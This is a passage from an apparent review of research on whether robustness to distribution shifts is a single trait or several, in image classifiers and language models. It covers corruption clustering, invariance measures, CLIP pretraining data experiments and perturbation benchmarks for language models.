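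The correlations also depend on technical details. The correlation between defocus blur and ObjectNet is 0.39 when the blurred images are loaded from saved files and −0.04 when the program applies the blur in memory. Taori and colleagues warn against treating the correlations as causal, since networks trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

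### Six groups of corruptions

Laugros and colleagues trained their own models instead of starting with existing ones. To compare two corruptions, such as blur and noise, they trained one copy of a small network on clean pictures, a second on clean and blurred pictures, and a third on clean and noisy pictures. They then asked how much of the benefit of training on one corruption carried over to the other.

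Let R(m, c) be the accuracy of model m on pictures with corruption c, divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. The overlapping score of corruptions 1 and 2 is

O = max{0, ½ × [(R(m₁, 2) − R(m₀, 2)) / (R(m₂, 2) − R(m₀, 2)) + (R(m₂, 1) − R(m₀, 1)) / (R(m₁, 1) − R(m₀, 1))]}

where m₀ is the network trained on clean pictures, m₁ the one trained with corruption 1 and m₂ the one trained with corruption 2. The first fraction is the improvement on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, as a share of the improvement from training on corruption 2 directly. The second fraction is the reverse.

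Suppose the clean network keeps 40 percent of its accuracy on blurred pictures and 30 percent on noisy ones. Training on blur raises these figures to 80 and 45 percent, and training on noise raises them to 50 and 80 percent. On noisy pictures, blur training achieves (45 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.30 of the gain from noise training. On blurred pictures, noise training achieves (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25 of the gain from blur training. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.275. A score of 1 would mean that the two kinds of training work equally well on both kinds of picture.

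The researchers computed this score for every pair of 40 corruptions, using a ResNet-18 network and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then clustered the corruptions by their lists of 40 scores, which produced six categories. Five are easy to interpret: spatial transformations, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained artifacts such as noise, and color distortions. The sixth is mixed, and its members overlap with each other much less.

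The number six is partly a choice. Laugros and colleagues increased the number of categories until the average correlation between lists in the same category passed 0.5. A stricter threshold would have given more categories. The clustering also doesn't test for a common factor. If every pair of corruptions overlapped by an additional 0.3, the lists would all shift by about the same amount and the program would produce nearly the same groups.

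Their check on existing models is a better test of a common factor. They measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost on each corruption. Of these, 15 had some robustness training or other special treatment, and 6 were plain counterparts. The accuracy drops correlated at 0.67 on average for two corruptions in the same category, but at only 0.10 for two in different categories. A strong common factor with positive loadings on all 40 corruptions would have made the correlation between categories much higher.

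Laugros and colleagues also built thousands of small benchmarks from the 40 corruptions and correlated them with five natural test sets: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The average correlation was 0.67 for benchmarks with three corruptions from each of two categories, and 0.75 for benchmarks with three from each of all six. This 12 percent increase supports the idea that natural shifts draw on several kinds of robustness, but it is small. If the categories were unrelated and a natural shift depended equally on all six, the correlation should have risen by a factor of √(6/2), or about 1.7. So even two categories seem to capture much of what the natural shifts share with the corruptions. One candidate for this shared part is in-distribution accuracy, because measuring robustness by the accuracy drop does not remove its influence.

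### Why the counts differ

The studies differ in their shifts, their models, their scores and their treatment of accuracy.

| | Djolonga and colleagues | Taori and colleagues | Laugros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, from 12 groups | The non-standard models among 204 | 21, of which 15 had special training or design |
| Shifts | 23 scores, no attacks | Corruptions, stylized pictures and attacks against seven natural shifts | 40 corruptions |
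| Score | Residual after a linear regression | Effective robustness on the logit scale | Accuracy drop |
| Accuracy removed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | One component above chance | Correlations from −0.64 to 0.84 | Six categories, 0.67 within and 0.10 between |

Removing accuracy from the scores cannot easily explain the difference, because leaving it in usually makes many dimensions look like one, yet the study that left it in found more groups. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable in-distribution accuracies, which would make the correction unnecessary. This is doubtful, because their 21 models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt network pretrained on Instagram pictures, and Taori and colleagues list networks matching these descriptions at 62.4 and 84.2 percent on ImageNet. Accuracy could lower the average correlation between categories only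 if more accurate models lost less on some corruptions and more on others.

The choice of score also explains little of the disagreement. The residuals of Djolonga and colleagues and the effective robustness of Taori and colleagues measure nearly the same thing, yet the first gave one dimension and the second gave correlations of both signs. The scale may matter, because the first apparently used raw percentages and the second used logits.

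The selection of shifts probably accounts for some of the difference. The 23 scores could be eight summary scores plus one for each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, in which case about two thirds of them measured image damage. Laugros's list also included color distortions and spatial changes such as rotations, and Taori's included attacks, which makes separate abilities easier to detect. But ImageNet-C alone contains blurs, noise and changes in lighting, which belong to three of the six categories. If 24 scores fell into three groups of eight, with the correlations that Laugros and colleagues found (0.67 within groups and 0.10 between them), the first three eigenvalues would be 7.3, 4.9 and 4.9. Parallel analysis would very likely detect a second eigenvalue of 4.9, since shuffled tables give about 2.4. If the 39 models had behaved like the 21, the analysis of the 39 should have found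 more than one dimension.

The remaining difference between the studies is their models. The 39 classifiers differ mainly in architecture, size and training data, and only a few were trained to fix a particular weakness. Laugros's 21 models include networks trained on rotated pictures, noise, stylized pictures and adversarial examples. Each kind of training can raise robustness to some corruptions without changing robustness to others, which lowers the correlations between categories. Adversarial training has a similar effect in Taori's table. So the number of dimensions seems to depend on why the models differ. Robustness looks like one trait among models that differ in general quality and data, and like several among models trained to fix different weaknesses.

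This is the best supported of the reasons, but it remains an inference because none of the three studies ran the same analysis on both kinds of models. Taori and colleagues published their test results, so anyone could make that comparison by running a parallel analysis separately on the standard models, those with robustness training and those trained on extra data.

### Measured invariance and accuracy

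Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, measured two invariances directly, whereas the studies so far infer them from accuracy. They gave each model a picture and a changed copy, either rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or turned gray. If the model named different classes for the two, it scored 0 on that picture. If it named the same class, it scored √(p × q), where p and q are its confidence in the two answers. For example, a model that gives the same answer with confidence 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

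The researchers applied this to 150 models on eight ImageNet test sets, including sketches, renditions, blurred pictures and ImageNet-A. On every set, models with higher invariance scores tended to be more accurate. The correlation between invariance score and accuracy on the logit scale was 0.88 to 0.94 for rotation and 0.84 to 0.94 for gray copies.

On the face of it, this suits both explanations. Accuracy after a shift goes with invariance, as the separate-invariances explanation says, but the two invariances also go with each other. On ImageNet-R, rotation invariance correlated with accuracy at 0.928 and gray invariance at 0.940. Two quantities that both correlate so highly with a third cannot be independent, and the lowest correlation they could have here is

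0.928 × 0.940 − √((1 − 0.928²) × (1 − 0.940²)) ≈ 0.745

Among these models, invariance to rotation and invariance to color are closely linked, though a network could in principle have one without the other.

However, the invariance score may be measuring something broader, because it rises with confidence, and accurate models tend to be more confident on pictures they recognize. Deng and colleagues also tried Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much a model's full list of class probabilities changes between the two pictures. If invariant models are more accurate, this change should correlate negatively with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only −0.17 on ImageNet-R, −0.30 on ImageNet-A and +0.13 on sketches. They attribute the weaker results to the divergence measure, which can count two vague and contradictory answers as similar. Their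 objection is fair, but the strong correlations still depend on a measure that includes confidence.

Another sign that general model quality plays a part is that rotation invariance correlated with accuracy about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on renditions and sketches. If invariance helped mainly by letting models handle rotated objects, we would expect it to matter more on some test sets than on others. Deng and colleagues did not regress out in-distribution accuracy, so their results can't show whether invariance explains anything beyond what that accuracy does. They acknowledge that networks designed to be invariant to rotation might not follow the trend.

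### Adversarial robustness against 106 benchmarks

Djolonga and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their analysis, and a later study suggests that this omission matters. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared the accuracy of 118 vision models under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks from a library called Brain-Score. Some of these benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and some compare its mistakes with those of people. A third class, called engineering benchmarks, includes distorted pictures and other shifted data.

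Average scores explained little of the variance in accuracy under attack, at most 27 percent for engineering benchmarks, at most 13 percent for neural benchmarks and about 7 percent for behavioral benchmarks. Individual benchmarks varied widely in their correlation with that accuracy, and the engineering benchmarks alone had correlations at both ends of the scale. The six benchmarks with the highest positive correlations all concerned texture or shape, for example whether a model names an object by its outline when the surface pattern suggests something else.

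This pattern is hard to reconcile with one factor that raises robustness to everything, including attacks. It is weaker evidence about distribution shifts, since many of the 106 benchmarks measure likeness to brains or to human behavior. Hoak and colleagues also did not control for in-distribution accuracy. With 106 benchmarks and three attack strengths, some of the extreme correlations will be due to chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for the top six because they share a theme.

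### Newer models

No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the component analysis of Djolonga and colleagues on newer image classifiers, so it is unknown whether the single dimension they found would also appear in models pretrained on billions of captioned images. Several recent studies that report robustness to more than one shift give some indication.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) compared 55 pretrained models with a trend fitted to 78 models trained only on ImageNet. Some of the 55 had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest had trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. A common factor could still explain these results if ImageNet-V2 had a loading near zero, but a factor with near-zero loadings on many shifts would no longer be common.

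*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) tested CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to their captions, on pictures annotated with ten visual factors, such as pose and background. CLIP models were generally more robust than other models on six of the factors, but less robust on pose. The scoring makes these abilities look more separate than they are, because it compares a model's accuracy on each factor with its accuracy on all the annotated pictures together. A model that is above the trend on several factors has to be below it on others, much as Krakauer's five remainders had to cancel out.

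*CNS-Bench* increased the strength of each shift in steps and found that the point at which a classifier begins to fail depends on both the classifier and the shift. Failures grew gradually as snow increased, while most failures under a cartoon style came at about the same strength. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that spurious correlations were much harder for models than other shifts, and harder than even some combinations of them. Neither finding establishes how many robustness traits there are, because shifts can differ greatly in difficulty and still rank models in the same order.

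*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has a table suited to a new analysis, with separate scores for each model's adversarial robustness, robustness to corruptions and robustness to other kinds of images, each divided by the model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images. A new analysis would still have to regress out accuracy, because dividing by it can make more accurate models look more robust than they are, as can using the accuracy drop.

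## Language models: a robustness factor or general ability

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from so much text that nobody can say exactly which questions come from the same source as their training data. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark's original questions with its accuracy on altered versions, with changed wording, spelling or surrounding text. These alterations are mostly mild distribution shifts. Language models also differ enormously in general ability, and an able model tends to do well on any version of a question. When scores on several altered tests rise and fall together across models, the common cause could therefore be robustness or just skill at the task.

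### Consistency across 24 versions of a question

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness is mostly a matter of skill. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Nine models answered every question in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions (none, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or random characters at both ends) and two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

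Their measure of robustness is output consistency. A model is consistent on a question if all 24 of its answers are equivalent, so

output consistency = questions with the same answer in all 24 versions / all questions

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured the accuracy and consistency of nine models on six datasets. A model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as consistent. The 54 pairs of scores lie close to a line with a slope of 1.05, and accuracy explains 92.4 percent of the variance in consistency. On the film reviews, for instance, the models were 95 to 97 percent accurate and 81 to 94 percent consistent. The researchers conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that measuring it separately may deserve less effort.

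A highly accurate model will be somewhat consistent by chance, so they compared each model with a random baseline. The baseline treats each version as an independent trial, with the model's overall accuracy as the chance of success. At 97 percent accuracy, the chance of 24 correct answers is 0.97²⁴, or about 0.48, and at 80 percent it is below 0.01. All the models beat the baseline, by an average of 43 points on the film reviews and 63 on a reading-comprehension dataset called BoolQ.

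This baseline is easy to beat because questions differ in difficulty. A model that always answers the same 90 percent of questions correctly and repeats its wrong answer on each of the others has a consistency of 100 percent, while the baseline is 0.9²⁴, or 8 percent. The gap arises because the model's errors concentrate on particular questions, as almost any test-taker's would.

The figure of 92.4 percent also combines differences between datasets with differences between models. Average accuracy ranged from 97 percent on the film reviews to 45 percent on the graduate-level questions, while the models' accuracies on any one dataset were usually much closer together. Based on the published accuracies, about 87 percent of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets. The line therefore mostly shows that models waver more on hard datasets than on easy ones. Testing for a robustness factor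 requires checking whether some models waver less than others on the same questions.

The correlation between performance and robustness can be very different across models than across datasets. On an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 across datasets. Their appendix lists 14 models on two of the datasets, and the correlation across those models works out to 0.98 on the easy one, WikiTableQuestions, and −0.11 on the hard one, FinQA. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score on FinQA, at 4 percent, and the highest robustness, at 63 percent. The benchmark measures robustness by how little a model's score varies between versions of a question, so a model that fails every version counts as robust.

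### Do rewordings act as interchangeable noise?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also claim that different perturbations are "largely equivalent" ways of injecting noise. If so, there would be only one kind of robustness to measure, at least for mild changes. Their evidence is an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores each setting accounts for. About 70 percent of the tests showed no significant effect, and no setting accounted for more than about half a percent of the variance.

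This analysis compares how much each perturbation lowers scores on average, and two perturbations can have the same average effect even if handling them takes separate abilities. Suppose that tabs lower the scores of half the models by five points and random characters don't affect them, while the other half show the reverse. Each perturbation then lowers scores by 2.5 points on average, so the analysis finds no difference between them, even though the models that handle tabs best handle random characters worst. Detecting this would require a separate score for every model on every perturbation, but output consistency combines all 24 versions into one figure.

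The paper also reports a case in which accuracy fails to predict consistency. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78 percent of questions and the smaller on 56 percent. The fitted line predicts a gap in consistency of about one point. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap, although this pair was picked out as an example. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 6-point gap in accuracy went with a 40 percent difference in consistency.

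The larger model therefore seems more robust than its accuracy alone would predict, as an image classifier can be. The published figures don't show whether it resists every perturbation better or only some. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models can differ in inherent robustness but consider the effect modest. They also caution that they tested only light rewordings that preserve meaning and, to save money, left out models with private parameters. Their conclusions may not extend to adversarial attacks, changes of meaning or tasks that involve tools.

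### General factors in tests of ability

Factor analyses of ordinary benchmarks are strong evidence that language models differ in something general. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

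These benchmarks cover different tasks, and none is an altered version of another, so the factor does not measure how well a model copes with a change. It does indicate how strongly scores correlate when ability is not controlled for. If one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance, a typical loading is √0.75, or 0.87, and two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.75. So if accuracy on misspelled questions correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on questions padded with irrelevant text, that would not be evidence of a robustness factor, because we would expect the same correlation between two unrelated ability tests. The relevant correlation is between the residuals after regressing out accuracy on the original questions.

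Pooling language models from different periods strengthens the general factor. Krakauer added language models to a four-test table in order of release and recomputed the first component at each step. Its share of the variance stayed above 90 percent and ended at 93.3 percent, well above its share among the newest models alone. Scores on tests of misspelled or padded questions would probably also correlate more strongly in a table that pooled old and new models. The correlations that remained after Krakauer removed each period's own first component were less stable. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and at 0.13 among those from the following six months. Each period had at most eight models, so chance may account for much of the change.

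*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor in scores on 19 reasoning tasks is largely a proxy for model size, measured by number of parameters. Regressing out size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. The eigenvalue fell by only a fifth, so size explains part of the factor but not most of it. Differences in training between models of equal size presumably explain some of the rest.

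Parallel analysis kept five factors in Kearns's raw scores and six after the correction, compared with one in the ten-benchmark study. Kearns had more tests and a large sample of models, which makes small factors easier to detect.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Safety benchmarks give a different picture from ability benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 language models on eight of them. Item response theory is a method from human testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that model m gives the rewarded answer to question j is

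P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(j) × (θ(m) − b(j))))

where θ(m) is the model's ability, b(j) is the question's difficulty and a(j) is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds with probability 0.88 if the discrimination is 2, and 0.62 if it is 0.5.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this equation to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance but fitted poorly, with an error of 0.32. Researchers usually accept values up to about 0.10. Two factors explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent, and only the three-factor solution met their criterion for a good fit.

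The factors are named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests load at one end of refusal strictness, and a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful loads at the other. Two of the refusal benchmarks correlate with that last benchmark at between −0.67 and −0.77, so a model can raise its score on those two by refusing nearly everything. A single factor could still account for this trade-off, since loadings can be negative. Truthfulness is harder to fit into a single factor because it correlates with refusal strictness at only 0.01.

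The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used two forms of parallel analysis. The form that matched their factor method kept three factors, the form based on principal components kept two, and they say they cannot cleanly decide between the two results.

This result is only an analogy for robustness, because the benchmarks measure refusal, truthfulness and harm, and the analysis does not compare a model's behavior before and after a shift. It does show that a single factor can fail to summarize language-model scores, even though one readily summarizes scores on ability tests. The same could be true of robustness scores after controlling for ability.

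### Comparing robustness across kinds of change

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have factor-analyzed the robustness of many language models to several kinds of distribution shift after controlling for general ability. Smaller studies provide partial evidence.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports how much accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original level, when researchers changed questions with polite or random rewordings. The table shows five models that lost accuracy under both.

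| Model | Polite rewording | Random rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −2.23 | −6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.49 | −25.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −4.59 | −10.16 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | −14.15 | −12.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −18.64 | −35.68 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.7. GPT-5-nano loses the least and Gemma-2-2B the most in both, which is consistent with a common factor, but Qwen2.5-1.5B drops from second place to fourth. Five models are too few to distinguish a correlation of this size from chance.

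Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, studied agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps or the tool descriptions, one at a time. In each case they removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, giving 12 types of alteration. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional work such as investment banking and one of work across software applications. More capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their original score, but the association was weak and not significant.

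The same ten models ranked almost independently on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 calculated from the published losses. Claude Opus 5 lost the smallest share of its score on the software benchmark but was only sixth on the professional one. The low correlation is weaker evidence against a general robustness trait than it appears, because the losses are noisy. GLM-5.2 scored 16 percent on the unaltered software tasks, equivalent to four tasks out of 25, and 7.1 percent on the altered ones, a loss of 56 percent. With one fewer success on the unaltered tasks, the loss would have been 41 percent. Noise of this size pushes the correlation between two benchmarks toward zero even if a common trait exists.

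Xu and colleagues also correlated the 12 families with one another, after removing the effects of the original score and of which model was running. Families that altered the same thing, such as the tool descriptions, tended to overlap more in the tasks they damaged than families that shared only a type of alteration. This resembles the groups of image corruptions that Laugros and colleagues found, but it groups the families by the tasks they damage, so it cannot show whether a model that copes with faulty tool descriptions also copes with missing information. Only five models had separate scores for each family on both benchmarks, far too few for a factor analysis of 12 families.

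*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) adjusts for ability more simply. It tests four models on grade-school mathematics problems with seven kinds of alteration at increasing severity, and defines a model's collapse point as the lowest severity at which its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems included extra context, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, which suggests that tolerance of extra context is at least partly a separate ability. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions.

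*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also adjusted for each model's starting level and found no support for a uniform robustness ranking of model families. A narrow spread of scores can also keep correlations low, as it did on ImageNet-V2. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most agents scored near the maximum on robustness to faults and to changes in their environment, while robustness to paraphrased instructions varied substantially.

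A proper test would give a hundred or more models a clean version and several altered versions of the same questions, then regress out ability on the logit scale before the factor analysis. This is feasible, since 134 models, six alterations and 1,000 questions would require about 940,000 answers, roughly as many as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set out to collect for their safety study. Precision is the bigger difficulty. If an alteration changes whether a model is right on 10 percent of 1,000 questions, the estimated change in accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. Mild rewordings may lower most models' accuracy by only a point or two, in which case the differences between models would be largely noise, and a real common factor could look like many unrelated abilities.

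## How varied pretraining could raise robustness to many shifts at once

Pretraining on a large and varied set of images is the most studied candidate for a shared cause of robustness to different shifts. Researchers test it by varying the training data and measuring which scores change, and nearly all of these experiments use image classifiers.

### From varied pictures to usable features

Most of an image classifier's network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of them. Pretraining shapes the features. Fine-tuning, a second round of training on the target task, then sets the last layer's weights and often adjusts the features too.

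A broad pretraining dataset shows mugs in bright and dim light, from above and from the side, in photographs and in cartoons. Color and shading vary across these pictures, but the handle and outline mostly stay the same. Features that respond to handles and outlines therefore help with all of the pictures, and training strengthens them. If someone later fine-tunes the network on mugs photographed in a single kitchen, the last layer can give weight to these existing features. The classifier may then still work on pictures from a dim warehouse, although nobody trained it on warehouses.

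A small calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a classifier has to tell mugs from bowls using two features, outline and texture, and each averages +1 for mugs and −1 for bowls. Both vary around their averages, independently and with a normal distribution, outline with a variance of 1 and texture with a variance of v. The most accurate classifier computes

score = outline + texture / v

and answers "mug" when the score is positive. In a set of studio photographs, texture might hardly vary, with v = 0.25, which gives it a weight of 4. In a collection that also contains drawings and plastic toys, v might be 4 and the weight 0.25. Now take a sketch of a mug with an outline of +1 and a misleading texture of −1. The studio classifier gives it 1 − 4 = −3 and calls it a bowl, while the other classifier gives it 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and calls it a mug.

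Three possible causes of robustness are separate in this example, though people often confuse them. The amount of data affects how precisely training can estimate the best weights, but not what the best weights are. The variety of the data changes v, which changes the best weights. The richness of the features determines whether the network has an outline feature to put weight on.

Varying texture in the pretraining images reduces only the classifier's reliance on texture. If every mug in those images stands on a wooden table, the classifier will still use the table to recognize mugs. Varied pretraining can therefore raise robustness to many shifts only if the images vary in many ways. The common cause of that robustness would then be many invariances that the network learns together.

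### Scaling the pretraining set

Djolonga and colleagues, whose factor analysis found one component, also pretrained networks on between 1 million and 13 million pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet. They tried several lengths of training at each dataset size, then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet. For their large network, going from the smallest set with the shortest training to the full set with ten times as many training steps cut the error on most shifted test sets by 20 to 30 percent. A cut of 25 percent would take an error rate of 40 percent down to 30. Error fell least on the YouTube video set.

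A common cause should produce this pattern, but the data and the number of training steps changed together. The other combinations show that both are needed, since the longest training gave lower accuracy than a shorter schedule unless the network had the full 13 million pictures. Replacing a standard network with a deeper and wider one cut the error by a further 5 to 20 percent. These are also reductions in raw error, which falls whenever a model gets better at everything. But Djolonga and colleagues report that scale improved ImageNet accuracy only marginally compared with accuracy on shifted data, so the accuracy trend probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

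To see what the larger networks had learned, they then cut 614 objects out of photographs, pasted them onto 867 backgrounds, and varied the object's size, position and angle one at a time. For position, they divided the accuracy at each point of a grid by the accuracy at the network's best points. A network that scores 80 percent on centered objects and 40 percent on objects in a corner would get about 0.5 for that corner. As the pretraining set grew, these scores became more even across positions. The same happened for angles and sizes, most of all for small objects.

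So one change improved three invariances that Djolonga and colleagues could measure separately. The result fits a common factor and the earlier example of six separate invariances equally well.

### Size, captions or source

Bigger datasets usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. CLIP was far more robust to new kinds of pictures than earlier classifiers, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this robustness: the size of the training set (400 million pictures), where the pictures came from, the captions, the text prompts that turn CLIP into a classifier, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to give matching pictures and captions similar features and mismatched ones different features.

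To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with these captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with class labels. On most shifts the two kinds of model followed the same accuracy trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

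They also tried the reverse, keeping a web collection but dropping most of the language. They trained a network without text on 15 million Flickr pictures from YFCC, teaching it to recognize altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 percent on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

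The loss and the prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Models trained on ImageNet alone with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Some of more than a hundred prompt variations raised it, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment on dataset size, relying instead on the finding of Taori and colleagues and of Miller and colleagues that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

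The remaining explanation is the source of the images. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from a more diverse training distribution, but they did not measure diversity. Flickr images from YFCC differ from ImageNet's in many ways, and any of these differences could explain the robustness. The comparison by Shi and colleagues showed that CLIP's advantage also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution.

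In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs from each of six sources and plotted the accuracy trend for each. The sources were YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and the web collections Conceptual Captions and LAION. The best source depended on the shift, which suggests that a source's quality is not a single quantity. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources followed the same trend line.

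If variety itself raises robustness, mixing sources should help. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the trend for these models fell between the trends for models trained on 15 million pictures from either source alone. Having only half as much data from the better source doesn't explain this, because training on all 30 million pictures gave the same intermediate trend. As they changed the proportions, the trend moved smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, also gave the same trend as the mixture.

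The mixed collection was more varied than either source, yet for each shift, a network trained on it was less robust than one trained on the better source alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more kinds of pictures make a network more robust to everything. It fits better with the idea that a network learns different invariances from each source, and learns them more weakly from a mixture. However, Nguyen and colleagues used small collections and, for most experiments, a single network design, so a larger network might have kept more of each source's benefits.

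### Varying one property at a time

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, changed the pretraining set one property at a time. They pretrained ordinary classifiers, then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, labeled with 182 species. The in-distribution test used the same cameras on other days, and the shifted test used different cameras. Miller and colleagues had found that pretraining on ImageNet moves models off the accuracy trend on this shift. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues replaced accuracy with a score that counts both missed and false identifications and averages over species, so that rare animals matter as much as common ones.

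| Property of the pretraining set | What changed | Robustness to new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Smaller random samples of ImageNet or of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs | Fell steadily. 25,000 pictures still helped, 5,000 hardly did |
| Detail of the labels | 1,000 classes merged into as few as 5 | Fell somewhat, but stayed above no pretraining |
| Kind of class | Only animals or only objects | No difference |
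| Classes against pictures per class | Four times more of one, less of the other, same total | No difference |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each class | No difference |
| Natural source | ImageNet or iNaturalist | No difference |
| Artificial pictures | Fractal patterns, or pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion | Much lower for fractals, equal for generated pictures until about 1 million |

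The amount of pretraining data mattered most, and the level of detail in its labels mattered somewhat. None of the changes to the data's variety had a noticeable effect. Pretraining on images of vehicles and furniture helped a wild animal classifier as much as pretraining on images of animals did.

This need not contradict the finding that dataset size leaves effective robustness unchanged, because the comparisons are different. Taori, Miller and their colleagues varied the size of the main training set, and their trend line came from models trained on that same kind of data. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data from a second source. A model with no pretraining falls on the trend line for wildlife cameras, and one pretrained on all of ImageNet falls on a higher line, so intermediate amounts should fall in between, much like Nguyen's mixtures. On this reading, the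 amount matters because it determines how much influence the second source has. The effect also levels off. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million pictures landed on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

The null results for variety have limited scope. Ramanujan and colleagues cut the number of subclasses by at most a factor of three, and every version still contained natural photographs taken by many people in many places. A collection of one dog breed photographed in a hundred settings varies little in breed but a lot in light and angle, and a shift to new cameras probably tests the second kind of variety. Pretraining on fractal patterns, which have no natural light or camera angle, did much worse. The study also relies mainly on one shift. Miller had already found with satellite pictures that pretraining does not help on every shift,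 and Ramanujan and colleagues found that in another collection it moved models off the trend for some pairs of picture styles but not others. Pretraining is therefore only partly a common cause of robustness across shifts.

### Rich features and the last layer

Richer features could explain why so many different pretraining sets improve robustness. To look for signs of this, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, counted the distinct visual concepts encoded in the final features of 16 robust CLIP networks and of less robust networks with the same architectures. The robust networks encoded many concepts, but so did non-robust CLIP networks trained on captioned ImageNet pictures. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that the number of concepts depends more on training with captions than on robustness.

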